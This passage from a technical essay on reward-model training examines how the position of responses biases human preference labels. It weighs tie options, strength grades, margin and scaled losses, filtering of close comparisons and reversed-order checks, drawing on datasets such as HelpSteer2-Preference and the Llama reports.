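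The effect also varies with how similar the two answers are. In the 2025 release, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and pairs with more similar wording had more ties. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor. Selecting near-ties by similar text will therefore collect a mixture of real ties and pairs that voters separate easily, such as the two medical answers with different doses. Xing's attention model would predict that pairs look less decisive when their differences are hard to spot, but near-copies on Arena look more decisive.

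These results describe models averaged over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in human comparisons of summaries, where the pairs most like near-copies are two summaries by the same model. They found a k of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), but the effect was not clear in the training part of the dataset alone. If the effect is real, position would influence forced choices between equally good summaries slightly more when both come from the same model, because more annotators would be undecided. The placement effect would be about 9 points for near-copies and 7 for unrelated answers, given the tie rates above and assuming 60% of guesses go to the first response.

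### Does the option remove the placement effect?

No published study appears to have had people judge the same pairs with and without a tie option. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* repeated its tests of automated judges with a prompt that allowed ties, and only Cohere's model became less biased. GPT-4 could also declare a tie in the MT-Bench tests, but it still favoured the first answer by 25 points when the same model had written both answers. For those judges, position evidently also affected comparisons they would not have called ties.

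People may differ, since their judgements are much noisier and they may be more comfortable admitting indecision. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to a format with or without a tie option, randomise which side each response appears on, and use pairs that separate raters had found close. The analyst should count each tie as half a win for each response, because leaving ties out can make a constant shift appear larger when annotators have a tie option.

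With this way of counting, the earlier models make different predictions for equally good responses. If position affects only guesses, with δ = 0.5 and 60% of guesses going to the first response, the tie option reduces the placement effect from 7.7 points to zero. If position adds a constant shift of 0.2 and ties follow the Rao–Kupper model with t = 1.1, the effect falls only from 10.0 points to 7.5. With about 1,100 judgments in each format, the drop from 7.7 to zero would reach two standard errors. That is a small fraction of the judgments developers already collect for a typical preference dataset.

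## Asking how much better the chosen response is

With a strength scale, annotators pick a winner on every pair and then say how much better it is. Unlike a tie option, the scale records which response an annotator prefers even when the preference is slight, but it labels that preference as weak. If position mainly decides near-ties, most of the choices it decides should fall in the lowest grade, which developers can give less weight in training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2's lead came mostly from "slightly better" labels, which fits this pattern, although a difference in quality could also explain it.

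*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open models, describes a scale with four grades. Annotators had to choose a response and then call it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade is almost a tie option, except that the annotator still names a winner. Its share rose dramatically over 14 weekly batches, because the models improved and annotators found it harder to choose between two good responses. (To evaluate the finished models, Meta used a seven-point scale that included "about the same".)

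HelpSteer2-Preference defines its lowest grade differently. Wang and colleagues told annotators to answer "slightly better" only if the responses did not differ in correctness or in how well they followed the instructions. If the responses otherwise seemed tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. Annotators who follow this rule break ties by length, so position can almost never affect the result. The lean towards Response 2 in the lowest grade could therefore be partly due to second responses being shorter, which an analyst could check in the released data.

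Once an analyst knows that a preference is weak, its direction may add little. Suppose the noise is normal, as before, and annotators answer "slightly better" whenever they perceive a difference smaller than 0.5. If the analyst treats these answers as ties, one judgment between two equally good responses has a Fisher information of 0.80. Also using their direction raises this only to 0.83, even if position has no influence. If "slightly better" covers differences up to 1, using the direction raises the information more, from 0.74 to 0.88. Standard reward-model training, by contrast, keeps the direction of a weak preference and ignores the grade.

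### How a grade enters the loss

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. Write Δr for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the other, and m for a number that depends on the grade. HelpSteer2-Preference uses 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The three losses are:

Plain Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(Δr)

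Margin loss = −log σ(Δr − m)

Scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δr)

Meta's researchers introduced the margin loss for Llama 2 so that the reward model would score responses further apart when annotators found them very different. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has roughly the same effect as repeating pairs with a strong preference in the training data.

The slope of each loss shows how strongly one label pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's:

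Plain push = σ(−Δr)

Margin push = σ(m − Δr)

Scaled push = m × σ(−Δr)

Suppose an annotator can't choose between the two birthday messages, picks the warm one because it is on the left, and rates it "slightly better". On another pair, the annotator rates one response "much better" because of its content. The table shows how strongly each label affects the reward model's training, depending on how the model already scores the pair.

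| Reward model's current scores | Plain, either grade | Margin, slightly | Margin, much | Scaled, slightly | Scaled, much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response 1 higher | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Chosen response 1 lower | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 2.19 |

When the reward model scores the responses equally, the label decided by position produces a gradient as large as the "much better" label does under the plain loss, 77% as large under the margin loss and a third as large under the scaled loss. These ratios matter more than the absolute sizes, because the developer can compensate for the absolute sizes by adjusting the learning rate.

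The margin can also enlarge errors on near-ties. Suppose one kind of response wins 55% of the labels only because it was more often on the favoured side, and all the labels are "slightly better". The plain loss is lowest when the reward model scores that kind of response 0.20 higher. With a margin of 1, it is lowest at 0.37, so the false advantage nearly doubles. Llama 2's lowest grade had a margin of 0, which avoids the problem, but HelpSteer2-Preference's lowest grade has a margin of 1.

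The scaled loss also settles at 0.20 in this example, because a weight shared by all the labels cancels out. Scaling reduces the error only if the same features also appear in pairs with stronger labels, which then get more weight.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which developers turn each grade into a probability that the chosen response is better, such as 65% for the lowest of four grades and 95% for the highest. When the reward model scores the responses equally, the lowest grade pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.15 and the highest with 0.45. The push from the lowest grade stops once the chosen response scores 0.62 higher, and reverses beyond that. A single lowest-grade label decided by position therefore can't create a large gap, whereas the plain and scaled losses keep pushing the scores apart, though ever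 more weakly.

### How much position error the weights could remove

The HelpSteer2-Preference figures allow a rough estimate of how much weighting would help. The table combines the share of tasks in each grade with Response 2's lead in that grade, on the assumption that the reward model starts by giving both responses in a pair the same score. The net push is the push towards Response 2 minus the push towards Response 1, as a share of the total push.

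The last row uses steeper weights from INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers asked GPT-4o to grade the pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives these weights as 1, 3 and 10 and also applies them to its own data.

| Loss | Share of push from "slightly better" labels | Net push towards Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43% | 6.5% |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 37% | 6.0% |
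| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 24% | 4.6% |
| Weight of 1, 3 or 10 | 12% | 2.7% |

If position caused the whole imbalance, the scaled loss would remove a little under a third of it and the margin loss less than a tenth. The steeper weights would remove more than half, but they make training depend on fewer labels. If all the labels are equally reliable, weights of 1, 3 and 10 protect the reward model against random errors about as well as 53% of the labels would with equal weights. For weights of 1, 2 and 3, the figure is 84%.

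### The 2024 comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each of the three losses on the same preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories. One group of models started from a general language model with a new scoring layer. The other group started from a regression model they had already trained to predict the separate helpfulness ratings.

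| Loss | From scratch | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before this extra training, so only the scaled loss raised its score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss makes the best use of preference strength.

The comparison tests the value of strength information, not whether position bias was removed. A reward model that learned more from clear differences could score higher on RewardBench even if position had never influenced an annotator. Wang and colleagues also removed tasks whose labels averaged to zero, so all three versions lacked many near-ties on which annotators disagreed.

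They argue that the scaled loss should be more robust to labelling errors, because these errors are more common among slight preferences. The three-day repeats in the memory study also suggest this, but they don't show how many of the errors come from position.

The evidence for the scaled loss is modest. An accuracy of 92% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.5 points, although testing the models on the same pairs makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. For each version, Wang and colleagues evaluated several saved copies of the model on RewardBench and reported the best, which raises the scores and makes small differences less reliable. Among models trained from scratch, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on difficult conversations and 2.7 on safety, but lost by 1.9 on reasoning.

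Wang and colleagues also used the three losses to train a language model directly with DPO, and report that the scaled version performed best, but its lead was small. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the scaled version scored 52.9, compared with 52.8 for the plain version and 52.6 for the margin version, with margins of error of nearly 3 points.

### Results before and after that comparison

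In Meta's earlier test, the margin loss slightly improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy. Without a margin, the model agreed with 62.5% of the human choices in the test set, compared with 63.0% with small margins (up to 1) and 62.9% with large ones (up to 3). In the highest grade, large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. In the lowest grade, accuracy was 54.5% without a margin, 55.0% with small margins and 54.3% with large ones.

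An accuracy of 54.5% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the labels in the lowest grade were a mixture of random guesses and choices based on content, at least 9% of them would have to be based on content for any model to reach 54.5%. The rest might be guesses, including some decided by position, or real preferences that the reward model failed to learn. Meta kept four grades for its next generation of models but dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew.

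Wang and colleagues adopted the scaled loss for the newer HelpSteer3-Preference because of the 2024 result, so the dataset's reward models are not an independent test of the method. Afsharrad and colleagues tested it independently by training three smaller language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and comparing the margin and scaled losses on two benchmarks. On RewardBench, the scaled loss did better in five of six comparisons, and by an average of 1.4 points over all six. On RM-Bench, it did better in only two of six and was 0.8 points worse on average. Differences of up to 5 points in either direction suggest that which loss does better depends heavily on the model and the benchmark.

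Afsharrad and colleagues also criticise both losses because developers have to choose the margins or weights by hand. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data, much as the Rao–Kupper model has a threshold for ties. The probability that an annotator's answer falls above a boundary ζ is:

P(answer above ζ) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − ζ)

The best version of this method had the highest score in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. It assumes symmetric boundaries, so "A is much better" requires the same size of difference as "B is much better". A version with separate boundaries for each direction scored lower in ten of the twelve. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but the more flexible version could also have learned symmetric boundaries, so its lower scores may instead reflect training difficulties.

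Those separate boundaries could help measure position bias directly, if A always stands for the response on the left and the analyst uses individual answers instead of averages. If position changed a response's appeal by a constant amount, every boundary would move by the same amount. If position only broke ties, only the boundary between the two "slightly better" answers would move. Stronger models in one slot would be less of a problem than in the raw HelpSteer2-Preference percentages, because the reward model would account for the differences in quality it can recognise.

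Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal a position effect of ordinary size. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the training labels with random ones, reward models scored as well on RewardBench as they did with clean data. Shifting every label by one grade also barely changed performance. A placement effect of 10 points on near-ties would alter far fewer labels than either test, so a developer could remove it and see no improvement. A more sensitive experiment would compare the losses on data with a known position error in the lowest grade and measure how much of that error each reward model learns.

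### What "slightly better" means to different people

Annotators can use the same grades very differently, but developers who weight labels by grade assume that they use them in similar ways. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, seven people compared videos and called each preference slight, clear or "much better". One annotator used "much better" for 5.2% of comparisons and another for 62.6%.

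The first annotator rarely used the top grade and treated "clearly better" as if it were the top, choosing it for 61.2% of comparisons. This annotator gave exactly the same answer as a colleague with similar habits 76% of the time, so rare use of the top grade was not a sign of erratic judgment.

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the annotator who often chose "much better" would have 1.3 to 1.5 times as much influence per comparison as the one who rarely did. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, the ratio would be 2.5 to 2.7. If the more emphatic annotator also favoured one side, weighting would amplify that bias. Developers could reduce the problem by estimating separate grade boundaries for each annotator, or by giving each annotator the same average weight, if pairs are assigned at random.

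Grades seem to carry some information about how likely other people are to agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on 7,165 judgments from HelpSteer3. It held out one annotator's answer at a time and, when the remaining annotators agreed on a winner, checked whether the held-out answer favoured the same response. Agreement was higher for stronger preferences, reaching 100% in the middle and highest strength groups.

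The perfect agreement may come from how the developers prepared the data. If HelpSteer3, like HelpSteer2-Preference, had no zero option and excluded tasks whose three retained answers were more than two steps apart, a dissenting answer could remain only when the other two annotators had both said "slightly better". Stronger preferences would then show perfect agreement automatically. The paper warns that its result depends on agreement among the other annotators and does not show that the steps between grades are equal, although weights of 1, 2 and 3 suggest they are.

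A grade can also combine the size of a difference with the annotator's confidence. Llama 2's lowest grade explicitly combines them, since "negligibly better" describes the responses and "unsure" describes the annotator. But an annotator can be unsure even when the difference is large. For example, an annotator comparing the medical answers may know that either 5 mg or 50 mg must be seriously wrong without knowing which.

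Under HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines, annotators should choose "much better" when only one answer is correct. They should search the internet when unsure, but some will still have to guess. If position leads them to guess wrong, the error enters the highest grade and receives three times the weight of a slight preference. Position errors would therefore collect in the lowest grade only to the extent that annotators grade by confidence. If annotators rated the size of the difference and their confidence separately, developers could give less weight to guesses without giving less to small but definite preferences.

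### The left and right ends of the scale

If the rating scale runs from "Response 1 is much better" on the left to "Response 2 is much better" on the right, annotators who tend to choose answers on the left of a scale will seem to favour the left response.

Researchers have studied this left-side bias in questionnaires for almost a century. MeasuringU, a user-experience research firm, estimated the effect at about 7.5% of a scale's range. It later re-examined six studies and found credible estimates in four. Three showed a bias to the left, of 1%, 1.8% and 2%, and one showed a bias to the right of 2.5%, for an average of 0.6% to the left. In the most recent of them, 546 IBM employees rated the same software on scales that ran in one direction or the other. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.9% to 5.8%, so a moderate bias either way remains possible even with a fairly large sample.

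On a scale from −3 to 3, an average difference of 0.6% between the two directions would shift answers by about 0.02 of a grade, which is less than the average lean of 0.065 of a grade towards Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference. If that dataset's scale ran from Response 1 on the left to Response 2 on the right, a left-side bias would have made the lean look smaller than it was.

The studies also show that a sequence effect can look like a position effect. In a 1991 study, all 102 students first answered the version with positive answers on the left, then the reversed version five weeks later, and their answers seemed to show a left-side bias. When other researchers repeated the study with 858 students and balanced the sequence, most groups scored lower the second time, whichever version they had seen first. Studies that repeat response comparisons in reversed order need the same balance,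 with half the annotators seeing each order first.

Questionnaires ask people to rate one statement or product at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons of two texts. Developers could test whether the scale's layout affects these comparisons by randomising the direction of the scale separately from the positions of the responses. If annotators favoured the left response whichever way the scale ran, the scale could not be the cause. If they favoured the left end of the scale even when it stood for the response on the right, the scale's layout would be the cause.

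## Discarding close comparisons

Instead of giving close comparisons less weight, developers can leave them out of training. This removes many guesses, including those decided by position, but it also removes evidence that two responses deserve similar scores. How much of each it removes depends partly on how developers identify close comparisons.

### What developers leave out

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues set aside outlying answers, then removed the 10% of tasks on which the remaining answers still differed widely and the 22% of samples whose answers averaged to zero. They considered such preferences too uncertain to train on. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators (a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 in the raw answers to 0.84 before the zero-average samples were removed and 0.88 afterwards. Removing disagreement automatically raises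 agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

The zero-average filter keeps most weak preferences, and "slightly better" accounts for 43% of the remaining labels. About a third of the pairs the filter removes (7.4% of all tasks) had received different helpfulness ratings, so many of them were probably not near-ties for the people who rated them.

Other developers filter comparisons by how strongly the annotator preferred one response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 of 821 judgments graded "much better", because slight preferences had proved less repeatable. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked directly. Both figures cover clear preferences only, but an assistant in everyday use would also face cases like the 530 that were discarded.

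Annotators for Llama 3 rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained on comparisons with the top two grades and discarded "samples with similar responses". In context, "similar" seems to refer to the annotators' grades rather than the wording. For Llama 2, the lowest grade became much more common as the models improved. If the same happened with Llama 3, this rule would discard more data over time, though Meta may have limited this by making the prompts harder after each round.

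Meta's data could still include some pairs of responses that are close in quality. Annotators sometimes edited the chosen response, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. The edit determined this ranking, so screen position can't have affected it, even if the improvement was slight.

Developers can also filter pairs before anyone judges them. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes screening responses by length, edit distance and similarity of meaning. Such a filter would discard the two medical answers that differ only in the dose. The developers also gave annotators a ranking suggested by a reward model. An undecided annotator might follow that suggestion, so it could decide near-ties much as position can.

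For its role-play data, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* accepted a label only if at least two human experts agreed. The paper filters out errors, in which labels contradict the recorded preference, and models disagreements about degree, such as whether the worse response is "normal" or "bad". This distinction is harder to apply to near-ties, where two careful people can prefer opposite responses without either making an error.

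The table shows what each kind of filter removes, and which labels decided by position can still get through.

| Basis of the filter | What it removes | Position-decided labels that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own grade | Preferences the annotator called weak | Guesses graded as clear preferences |
| Disagreement | Split votes, whatever their cause | Close pairs on which annotators share a lean |
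| Reward model's margin | Pairs with similar scores, or labels the model contradicts | Labels that happen to match the model's ranking |
| Reversed-order repeat | Pairs on which the answer changed | Guesses that happen to match the other answer |

Using a reward model to remove only the labels it contradicts will keep about half of all random guesses on near-ties, since a guess has an even chance of matching the model's ranking. Removing every pair with a small margin avoids this problem but also discards sound judgments.

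### What a reward model loses

Suppose readers prefer explanations with concrete examples. The first example adds 2 units to an explanation's score and a second adds only 0.2. A developer collects equal numbers of comparisons between explanations with no examples, one example and two. The reward model adds the same amount for every example.

If the developer discards the comparisons between explanations with one example and explanations with two, the reward model can learn the value of the second example only from pairs in which one explanation has no examples. The best fit then adds 1.38 units per example, compared with 1.01 when the close comparisons are included. The table shows how often the explanation with more examples wins, and how often each version of the model predicts that it will.

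| Explanations compared | True gap | True win rate | Predicted, clear pairs only | Predicted, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and one | 2.0 | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| None and two | 2.2 | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| One and two | 0.2 | 55% | 80% | 73% |

Training only on clear pairs makes a second example look almost seven times as valuable as it is. A language model trained with these scores would learn to add examples that readers barely want. Keeping the close comparisons reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because this reward model can't represent the smaller value of the second example.

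A more flexible reward model could learn the right gap from clear pairs alone by subtracting 2.0 from 2.2, but errors in both estimates would affect the result. Matching the precision of 100 direct comparisons of one example with two would take about 510 labels on each of the two clear pairs, or 1,020 in total.

Filtering by grade can also inflate gaps within a single kind of pair. If annotators sometimes call a pair clear and sometimes close, dropping the close judgments raises the better response's share of those that remain, just as dropping declared ties does. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) treats this inflation as a benefit, because noisy labels shrink the gaps a model learns too much and selecting pairs with large margins widens them again.

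The two errors need not be the same size. In the earlier example with an undecided zone of δ = 0.5, dropping the undecided answers inflated small gaps by 43%, more than the 12% by which guesses had shrunk them. Deng and colleagues also note that if the selected labels are perfectly separable, training can keep enlarging the gaps, so developers need to stop training early or penalise large values.

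Filtering may also change the mix of prompts. When Meta applied a strict quality filter to coding examples for Llama 3, benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Those examples were single answers for supervised training rather than comparisons, but discarding near-ties could have a similar effect if annotators find answers to some kinds of prompt especially hard to tell apart.

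### Training on large, small and negative margins

Deng and colleagues compared different margins directly. They selected sets of 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: human-rated summaries (TL;DR), human judgments of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH), and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set with DPO and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

They measured an external margin with a separate reward model and an implicit margin with a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The implicit margin depended on how much that training had raised the probability of each response. A negative margin means that the scoring model scored the response labelled as the loser higher. The table gives win rates in percent.

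| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin, largest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
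| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave results 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, although the smallest differences are within sampling error. The near-zero pairs were much better than pairs with strongly negative margins. On summaries, they also beat the full dataset, and pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than those near zero. A filter that required a large margin on both measures was more reliable, with win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%.

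*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that small margins were less useful. It generated 200 responses per prompt and paired them using a reward model's scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.6% when trained on pairs in which the winner scored two standard deviations above the mean and the loser one above. Pairs with larger gaps did significantly better, and the best results usually came from pairs with the winner two standard deviations above the mean and the loser two below. No pairing made the model worse than it was before training. The narrow pairing also taught the model to avoid an above-average response, so the small gap may not be the only reason for its poor result.

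In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed "difficult" pairs from UltraFeedback and from a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They measured difficulty by training models on half of the data and checking how badly those models predicted the labels in the other half. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback, or the hardest 40% of the smaller dataset, improved four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report win rates 9% to 16% higher than with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions.

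*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Qi, Xu and Jin kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps in each of four datasets, one with human preferences (SHP) and three with synthetic ones. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model on those pairs.

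The selected pairs beat a random 10% on all four datasets for both models. The language model's advantage was only 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-adjusted win rate. The reward model trained on the selected pairs beat the one trained on the full data for only one dataset, SHP, scoring 70.6% against 70.1% on RewardBench. The result is still impressive for a tenth of the data, but it is much weaker as evidence that the other 90% does harm.

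### Why the results conflict

Qi and colleagues rank gaps by their signed value, so a gap of −3 counts as smaller than a gap of zero. Their selection therefore starts with the pairs where the scoring model's scores most strongly contradict the label, and it reaches near-ties later, if at all.

The difficulty measure used by Gao and colleagues puts pairs in the same order. It is the loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the implicit gap in favour of the labelled winner. The loss is 0.05 at a gap of 3, 0.69 at zero and 3.05 at −3, so the hardest pairs are again those with strongly negative gaps. If both groups had used the same scoring model, Gao and colleagues would have discarded the pairs that Qi and colleagues kept.

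The 10% of pairs that Qi and colleagues selected may not include any near-ties. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a separate reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. If the scoring model in the Qi study contradicted at least a tenth of the labels, every selected pair would have had a negative gap. The study's mathematical argument assumes that gaps are zero or positive, so it doesn't explain why training on pairs with negative gaps should help.

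The gaps came from the scoring model, not the model being trained, so they don't support the argument's other claim, that small gaps produce larger updates. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that a model that starts DPO as a copy of its reference model has a gap of zero on every pair, so all pairs initially receive the same weight, whatever their ratings.

Different scoring models may explain part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the same dataset they were filtering, so a label that contradicted the model's score was often unusual for that dataset. Qi and colleagues used models aligned elsewhere, so a contradiction could reveal a preference those models had not learned. But Deng and colleagues also used an outside reward model, and the pairs it scored most negatively gave very poor results.

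Pairs with the most negative gaps may be harmful even in the Qi study. On SHP, keeping the lowest 5% gave a reward-model accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. The smaller set still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection, which reached 73.3%. A shortage of data therefore probably does not explain the drop, though the datasets differ in other ways.

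Wrong labels are the obvious explanation for negative margins. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that removing contradicted pairs improved two language models on almost all benchmarks. Gao and colleagues doubt that wrong labels explain their result, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the drop in performance. However, if that group contained both correct and incorrect labels, reversing them all would have corrected some and made others wrong.

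Gao and colleagues propose that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. In their tests, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that a fixed rule for discarding pairs may throw away data that a larger model could use.

The best cut-off also depends on the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs that the model already separates well, and sets the cut-off as a percentile of the initial gaps. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% on data with small gaps sharply worsened the results and produced repetitive text, while lowering it to 95% on data with large gaps also worsened the results. According to the paper, small-gap pairs are informative when their rankings are reliable.

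Even a simple rating threshold changes both the size and the makeup of a dataset. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required margin from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and raised the share won by a stronger teacher model's response from about 30% to 35–38%. Any change in performance could therefore come from the margin, the amount of data or the source of the winning responses.

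Deng and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on near-ties because they separated margins near zero from negative ones. Their near-zero pairs were less useful than random pairs, but the severe damage came from contradicted labels. If position decides only near-ties, its errors fall mostly on pairs that have little effect on training. If it also decides clear pairs, some of its errors will produce strongly negative margins, and a filter for contradicted labels should catch many of them. None of these experiments recorded which response annotators saw first, so they can't show which case is more common.

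### A second judgment in reversed order

Developers could instead show the pair again with the sides swapped and keep the label only if the same response wins. A label that depended on position will often fail this check. In the constant-shift model, the pairs that pass have a convenient property:

P(A wins both times) / P(B wins both times) = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

The position term b cancels exactly, but the utility gap doubles. A reward model trained only on consistent answers will therefore learn gaps twice as large as the real ones, even if the annotator has no position bias. A developer who knows this can correct the error by halving the learned scores. Uncorrected doubling could also explain much of the increase in *Who Judges Matters*, where the estimated preference for a model family roughly tripled among consistent pairs.

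Because answers change mostly on close pairs, the check shifts the training data towards clear ones, as the other filters do. After correcting for the doubling, the consistent answers retain all the information when a pair is exactly tied, about 65% at a gap of 1 and 10% at a gap of 3. On clear pairs, the occasional reversal is evidence that the gap isn't even larger.

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 judgments on pairs with a gap of 0.2. Judging 1,000 pairs once each gives about 550 correct labels and 450 wrong ones. Judging 500 pairs in both orders leaves about 250 consistent labels, of which 150 are correct and 100 are wrong. The consistent labels are more accurate, at 60% instead of 55%, but correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 50 instead of 100.

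Single judgments in random order are therefore usually the better use of the budget for a reward model that learns from many pairs. Second judgments make more sense for test sets, where every label should be reliable, or when the developer needs to measure a particular annotator's habits. Discarding the close pairs after one judgment requires no further annotation, but the developer loses the slight majority of correct labels among them and any information about position.

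Developers who pay for a second judgment could keep both. When the two judgments disagree, training on both pushes the reward model towards equal scores for the two responses, which preserves evidence that a filter would discard.

The cause of a single changed answer can't be determined from that answer alone. When two responses are equally good, an annotator with a constant shift of 0.2 chooses the first response in both orders 30% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased annotator, so seeing this once barely changes the odds that the annotator is biased. An average effect of this size needs about 200 repeats on near-ties to reach two standard errors.

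Choosing the first response both times is better evidence of careless clicking when the pair is clear than when it is close. At a gap of 3, a careful annotator without position bias would do this on only 4.5% of repeats, whereas someone who always clicks the first response would do it every time. However, clear pairs reveal little about annotators who follow position only when undecided.

A consistent answer doesn't rule out position bias either. Suppose an annotator has an undecided zone of δ = 0.5 and always picks the first response when undecided. About 43% of exact ties would pass the reversed-order check. In 55% of those, position decided the answer in one order, and that answer happened to match the judgment made in the other.

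*CriterAlign* (2026) used a reversed-order filter on an automated judge that compared code on separate criteria. Before filtering, the judge chose response A in 44.4% of verdicts and response B in 31.5%. The filter removed between 26% and 34% of verdicts (the paper's counts are inconsistent). Afterwards, the majority verdicts favoured B by 0.9 points, while the human labels favoured A by 1.6. This near-balance is encouraging, but removing order-sensitive verdicts should reduce a lean towards one side whether or not the remaining verdicts are correct.

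Developers can also reserve second judgments for doubtful pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that keeps a label when the current reward model predicts it with enough confidence, and has a language model judge the pair again when the prediction differs from the label. The paper also tests reusing discarded pairs with their labels reversed. For human data, a developer could send only the weak preferences to a second annotator, with the positions of the responses swapped.

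Some projects could run this check without buying more judgments. HelpSteer2-Preference already collected three to five answers per pair. If software randomised the sides separately for each annotator and recorded the order, developers could use the same answers to measure how often position changed the result on close pairs before deciding whether to discard those pairs.
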